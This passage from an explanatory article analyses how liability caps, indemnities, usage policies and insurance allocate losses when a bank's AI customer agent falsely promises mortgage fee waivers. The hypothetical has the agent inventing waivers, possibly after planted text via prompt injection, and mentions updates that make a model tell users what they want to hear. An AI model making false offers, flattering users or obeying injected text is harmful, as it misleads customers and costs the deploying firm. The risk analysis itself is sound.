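| Sierra | Platform works substantially as documented | Intellectual property claims over the platform | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; twice that for some data breaches |
| Anthropic | None about accuracy | Intellectual property claims over the service and its output | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
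| OpenAI (May 2025 version) | Service works materially as documented | Intellectual property claims over the service and its output | Payments in the previous 12 months, with no cap for gross negligence or willful misconduct |

When OpenAI updated its terms in January 2026, it kept the same exceptions to the cap, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

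The intellectual property indemnities are narrow. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that a customer modifies or combines with another company's products, as integrators routinely do. The indemnities also do not cover other kinds of claims, such as a borrower's complaint about a fee.

Buyers give broader indemnities than they receive. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customer has to cover third-party claims related to the application it builds, without any cap. If a mortgage customer sued OpenAI over the false waiver, the integrator would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. Sierra's clients cover claims that an AI agent broke the law, to the extent that the agent was developed by the client or on its behalf. A bank that wrote the instructions about fees could have to defend its own integrator, again without a cap.

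Sierra has separate terms for AI agents that contact customers first, for example to sell them something. These *Horizon Service-Specific Terms* (2026) treat the deploying firm as having made any offer the AI agent communicates. The terms bind only Sierra and its client, but a misled customer could cite them as evidence that both companies expected the AI agent's offers to count as the firm's.

### Human review of financial decisions

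Model providers also restrict what an AI agent may decide alone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review certain recommendations before a firm acts on them or gives them to a customer as advice. These include recommendations about whether to approve a mortgage, what rate to set, which investment a person should make, how to price an insurance policy and how to decide a claim. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation.

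General information and the application of a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgment need no review. Where the law allows, an insurer can also pay a claim in full without review, because that decision wholly favors the customer, but it can't reduce a claim without review. An AI agent can state a published early-repayment fee without review. It is less clear whether review is required when an agent chooses which borrowers deserve a waiver, because a waiver doesn't clearly fit any of the listed credit decisions.

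OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include finance, credit and insurance. The rule extends to transactions that materially affect a person's interests. It is broader than Anthropic's rule but less precise, because OpenAI does not specify who must review the action or whether $1,200 is material. A bank should settle both points with its integrator before the AI agent can move money.

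Anthropic's customers must cover third-party claims that arise from a breach of its usage policy, and the liability cap does not apply. The integrator usually holds that contract, so it has reason to impose the same rules on the bank. Intercom, for example, makes many of its clients promise to follow OpenAI's policies. Sierra's *Acceptable Use Policy*, as it appears on the website of the broadcaster Fox, even binds the people who chat with the AI agent. Providers thus bind everyone down the chain to their restrictions while bearing little of the cost of a wrong answer.

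### Who bears the $360,000

In the mortgage example, suppose the bank pays the integrator $240,000 a year, and the integrator pays the model provider $60,000 a year for the models behind this AI agent. Each contract caps liability at a year's fees. The bank has given up $360,000 in fees, and every claim succeeds:

1. The bank claims $360,000 from the integrator and recovers $240,000. It bears the remaining $120,000.
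2. The integrator claims that $240,000 from the model provider and recovers $60,000. It bears $180,000.
3. The model provider bears $60,000.

This is the best the bank can do under these caps, and small changes in the facts make it much worse off.

| What happens | Bank | Integrator | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims succeed up to the caps | $120,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Only the bank's claim succeeds | $120,000 | $240,000 | $0 |
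| The same, but three months into the first contract | $300,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The contract excludes the loss, or the bank cannot prove a breach | $360,000 | $0 | $0 |
| All 500 customers repay, and both claims succeed up to the caps | $360,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 |

The second row is more realistic than the first. Under Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms, a false answer alone would not breach the contract, so the integrator would need to show that the provider broke some other promise.

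The third row follows from Sierra's cap, which counts only fees the client paid in the 12 months before the problem began. After three months the bank has paid $60,000. An AI agent is probably most likely to make serious mistakes soon after launch, when the cap is lowest.

The bank's first difficulty is proving a breach. A false answer alone does not prove one, because the integrator promised only that the platform would work substantially as documented. An AI agent that answers 99% of mortgage questions correctly may well meet that standard. Without a specific promise about fees, the bank could lose its contract claim even with complete evidence of what went wrong.

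A contract that excludes indirect loss may also leave a bank to bear the compensation it pays to customers. English courts have distinguished direct from indirect loss since *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). Direct loss follows naturally from a breach, while indirect loss depends on special circumstances that the parties knew about. In *GB Gas v. Accenture* (2010), British Gas blamed a new billing system for losses that included about £8 million in compensation to customers. The Court of Appeal treated this compensation as direct loss, based on facts the parties had assumed for the hearing. A bank could argue that compensation to customers misled by its AI agent is also direct loss.

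Sierra's exclusion leaves less room for argument than Anthropic's, because it lists lost revenue separately from indirect loss, while Anthropic's gives lost revenue as an example of indirect loss. A waived fee looks very much like lost revenue. The $216,000 the bank might owe for misrepresentation looks more like compensation to third parties, so the bank's chance of recovering may depend on how it settles with its customers.

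If an outsider planted the text, the integrator might also rely on a term like Sierra's, which excuses delays and failures caused by events beyond a party's reasonable control. The bank could reply that prompt injection is a well-known attack that the integrator should have guarded against. Sierra's higher cap would probably not help the bank, because it covers breaches of the data-processing terms that lead to a security incident, and a false statement about a fee does not expose anyone's data.

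### The case for a cap

Suppliers have sensible reasons to limit their liability. Gabison and Xian observed that suppliers cannot foresee how customers will use an AI agent. Intercom explains in a guide for its clients' legal teams that a client is uniquely placed to judge whether its intended use is appropriate, given its regulatory duties.

Price also helps explain the limits on liability. Anthropic's terms describe these limits as "an essential basis of the bargain". A provider that earns $60,000 from an AI agent cannot sensibly accept unlimited responsibility for every mortgage the agent discusses unless it charges much more.

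The best argument for a liability cap may be that one fault can affect many clients at once. Suppose an integrator has 100 client banks that each pay $240,000 a year, or $24 million in total. If a new model causes a $360,000 loss at every bank, the losses come to $36 million. Even if each bank's claim is capped at a year's fees, the integrator could owe its entire annual revenue. Without the caps it might go bankrupt, and the banks would recover little and lose their AI agent.

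These are good reasons for some limit, but not necessarily for a limit of one year's fees. The fee reflects how much the bank uses the AI agent, which may have little to do with how much harm a mistake does. A low cap also weakens the integrator's reason to prevent errors. Once its liability has reached $240,000, further false statements cost it nothing under the contract, though it may still lose the client.

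Courts sometimes refuse to apply a liability cap. In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), faulty software from ICL overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax, so St Albans council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL had capped its liability at £100,000. The courts found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance and the council had little choice of supplier. The English rule on unreasonable terms applies mainly to suppliers' standard terms, so a bank that negotiated its cap would have a weaker case.

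California law governs Sierra's agreement, and Anthropic's for customers outside Europe. California courts are less willing to rewrite a deal between businesses. But in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. The rule does not extend to an ordinary breach of contract. An integrator that knew about the false waivers and deliberately hid them might lose its liability cap, while one that was careless would probably keep it.

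### Banks' weak bargaining power

In May 2026, three American trade associations and a standards initiative inside an advisory firm described the banks' difficulties in *Third Party Risk Management* (Consumer Bankers Association, 2026). They had held a roundtable with banks, including JPMorgan Chase and SoFi, and suppliers such as Anthropic. The participants did not necessarily endorse the paper.

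The paper argues that banks depend on so few cloud companies and model developers that they cannot credibly threaten to leave. As a result, banks often fail to get test results, audit rights or the contract terms they want. This argument is more convincing for cloud computing than for language models. Sierra already moves its clients' work between models from different providers, although a bank may find it harder to replace Sierra itself.

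Some small, newer suppliers respond poorly to reasonable questions because they do not know what regulators expect of banks. A bank can solve this by explaining the rules, but explaining them won't help much with a dominant supplier that understands them and still refuses.

The paper also recommends that regulators confirm that a bank need only supervise companies it has a contract with. The bank would check how well the integrator manages its own suppliers, and the integrator would pass the requirements on to the model provider. The paper notes that a bank can face legal obstacles even in asking to see a contract between two other companies. The proposal is realistic, but it works only if the integrator can get from the provider what the bank could not, and a small integrator may have even less bargaining power than the bank.

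The paper's main proposals concern information:

- Regulators would not criticize a bank for lacking information that it could not obtain commercially. The bank could use other sources, add its own controls or have senior management accept the remaining risk.
- Banks could report suppliers that refuse reasonable requests. Regulators could use the reports to decide which companies to examine under the Bank Service Company Act.
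- A standard questionnaire would replace the many similar requests that banks send to the same suppliers.
- Over time, examiners would give more weight to monitoring and "circuit breakers", which are controls and contractual rights that let a bank contain a failure quickly.

The threat of an examination might be enough to change a supplier's behavior, and the paper notes that only a handful of cloud companies and model developers are involved. But the paper does not recommend relying on the Act immediately, because examiners are scarce and it is unclear which suppliers the Act covers. It suggests asking Congress for new powers if the existing ones prove inadequate.

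The regulators' September proposal drops the 2023 guidance's lists of factors for contracts and monitoring, although the paper had recommended keeping that detail. Banks at the roundtable said it helped them in negotiations because they could show a reluctant supplier the relevant passage.

None of the recommendations would change liability caps. For the mortgage bank, the circuit breaker is probably the most valuable one. If software had stopped the AI agent from discussing fees after 50 false waivers, and 30 customers had relied on them, the bank would have lost $36,000. That is well below the cap in either contract and may be too little to justify a lawsuit.

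### Terms that would change the result

Because a breach is so hard to prove, the most useful change to the contract is a specific promise. The integrator could agree that the AI agent will state fees only as they appear in the current schedule and will never offer a waiver. Each of the 500 statements would then be a breach, unless the bank had supplied the wrong schedule. The contract should also define the bank's recoverable direct losses to include refunds and compensation to misled customers and any fees the bank has to give up.

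A higher cap need not cost much for a loss of this size. If the chance of a $360,000 loss is 5% a year, raising the cap from $240,000 to $360,000 adds $6,000 to the integrator's expected annual cost, or 2.5% of its fee. The integrator may reasonably ask for more than $6,000, because it also has to plan for a year when several banks claim at once.

If the bank negotiates a liability cap of three years' fees, or $720,000, it can recover its whole loss. The integrator then bears $300,000 and the provider still bears $60,000. If the integrator's contract with the provider also set the cap at three years' fees, or $180,000, they would each bear $180,000. But a higher cap helps the integrator only if the provider has also made a promise that it could breach, and a company selling a general-purpose model will rarely promise anything about mortgage fees.

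The integrator has a better chance of getting notice and information. Under the May 2025 terms, OpenAI notifies customers of an update that materially reduces what its service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate. An update that makes the model more likely to tell users what they want to hear may not count as such a reduction. The notice also goes to the integrator, not the bank, so the bank needs its own right to notice from the integrator.

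Sierra's clients own their customers' messages and the AI agent's replies. But when the contract ends, each company must return or destroy the other's confidential information, apart from backups and anything it needs for obligations that outlast the contract. The bank should copy the logs before then. In California a company generally has four years to sue over a written contract, so the bank may need logs that were deleted after a few months.

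Audit rights should cover the agent's answers as well as its security. OpenAI will send a customer its latest independent security audit once a year on request. For a bank worried about fees, the right to put 200 test questions to the live system every week would be cheaper and much more informative than a traditional audit.

Finally, the bank should limit its own indemnities. It could agree to cover claims that its fee schedule caused, but not those that arose from the integrator's software or choice of model.

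### Insurance

A company's general liability policy mainly covers injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation. It would not normally cover a claim from a borrower who has lost only a $1,200 fee. *Professional liability* insurance (errors and omissions cover) is more relevant because it covers financial losses from mistakes in a company's services. Many policies do not mention AI. A bank can argue that such a policy covers an AI agent's mistake like any other, but it may have to argue this with its insurer after the loss.

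Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An airline with such an exclusion might not be covered for a claim by the passenger who had an allergic reaction after an AI agent gave a false answer about peanuts. The exclusion would make little difference to the mortgage bank, because a general liability policy was unlikely to cover its loss anyway.

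The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. It excludes claims over any use of AI, specifically including promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer-service agent. A bank that accepts this wording would have no cover for the mortgage case, even if its policy would have covered the same mistake by an employee. Banks should check for such an exclusion at every renewal and ask the integrator to do the same.

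Specialist insurers have begun to fill gaps in cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays damages and legal costs when a customer or other third party sues over an AI tool that has underperformed. The insurer compares the tool's performance with the level expected at the start, so a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% could qualify.

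That condition could exclude the mortgage case. If the AI agent was 99% accurate both when the insurer assessed it and when it invented the waivers, its performance had not declined. The bank would need a policy that measured accuracy on fees separately, or one that covered individual errors regardless of the agent's average accuracy.

The German reinsurer Munich Re insures AI companies' performance guarantees. An integrator could promise a bank that its AI agent will state fees correctly in 99.9% of conversations, pay an agreed sum if the agent falls short, and recover the payment from the insurer. The bank would then have a guarantee that standard contract terms leave out. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, links insurance for AI agents to tests against its own safety standard. These tests might encourage integrators to fix problems before launch. However,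 insurers have few past claims on which to base their prices.

Even a policy that covers AI may not pay for a refunded fee. BancorpSouth settled a class action over overdraft charges for $24 million. In *BancorpSouth v. Federal Insurance* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit let its insurer refuse to pay because the policy excluded claims arising from fees. An insurer whose policy has similar wording could treat the false waiver as a dispute about a fee. Before the AI agent goes live, the bank's broker should ask for an exception to any such exclusion for false statements about fees.

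A large bank's deductible might be $1 million per claim, in which case it would pay the whole $360,000 itself. Insurance also rarely covers regulatory fines, and the FCA forbids firms to insure against its penalties.

If the bank's insurer pays, it can usually take over the bank's claim against the integrator. But it gets no better rights than the bank had, so the same $240,000 cap applies. The integrator's own insurance may be more valuable to the bank, because a high cap is useless if the integrator cannot pay. A bank that negotiates a $720,000 cap should also require the integrator to carry at least that much professional liability cover, with no AI exclusion, and to prove it each year.
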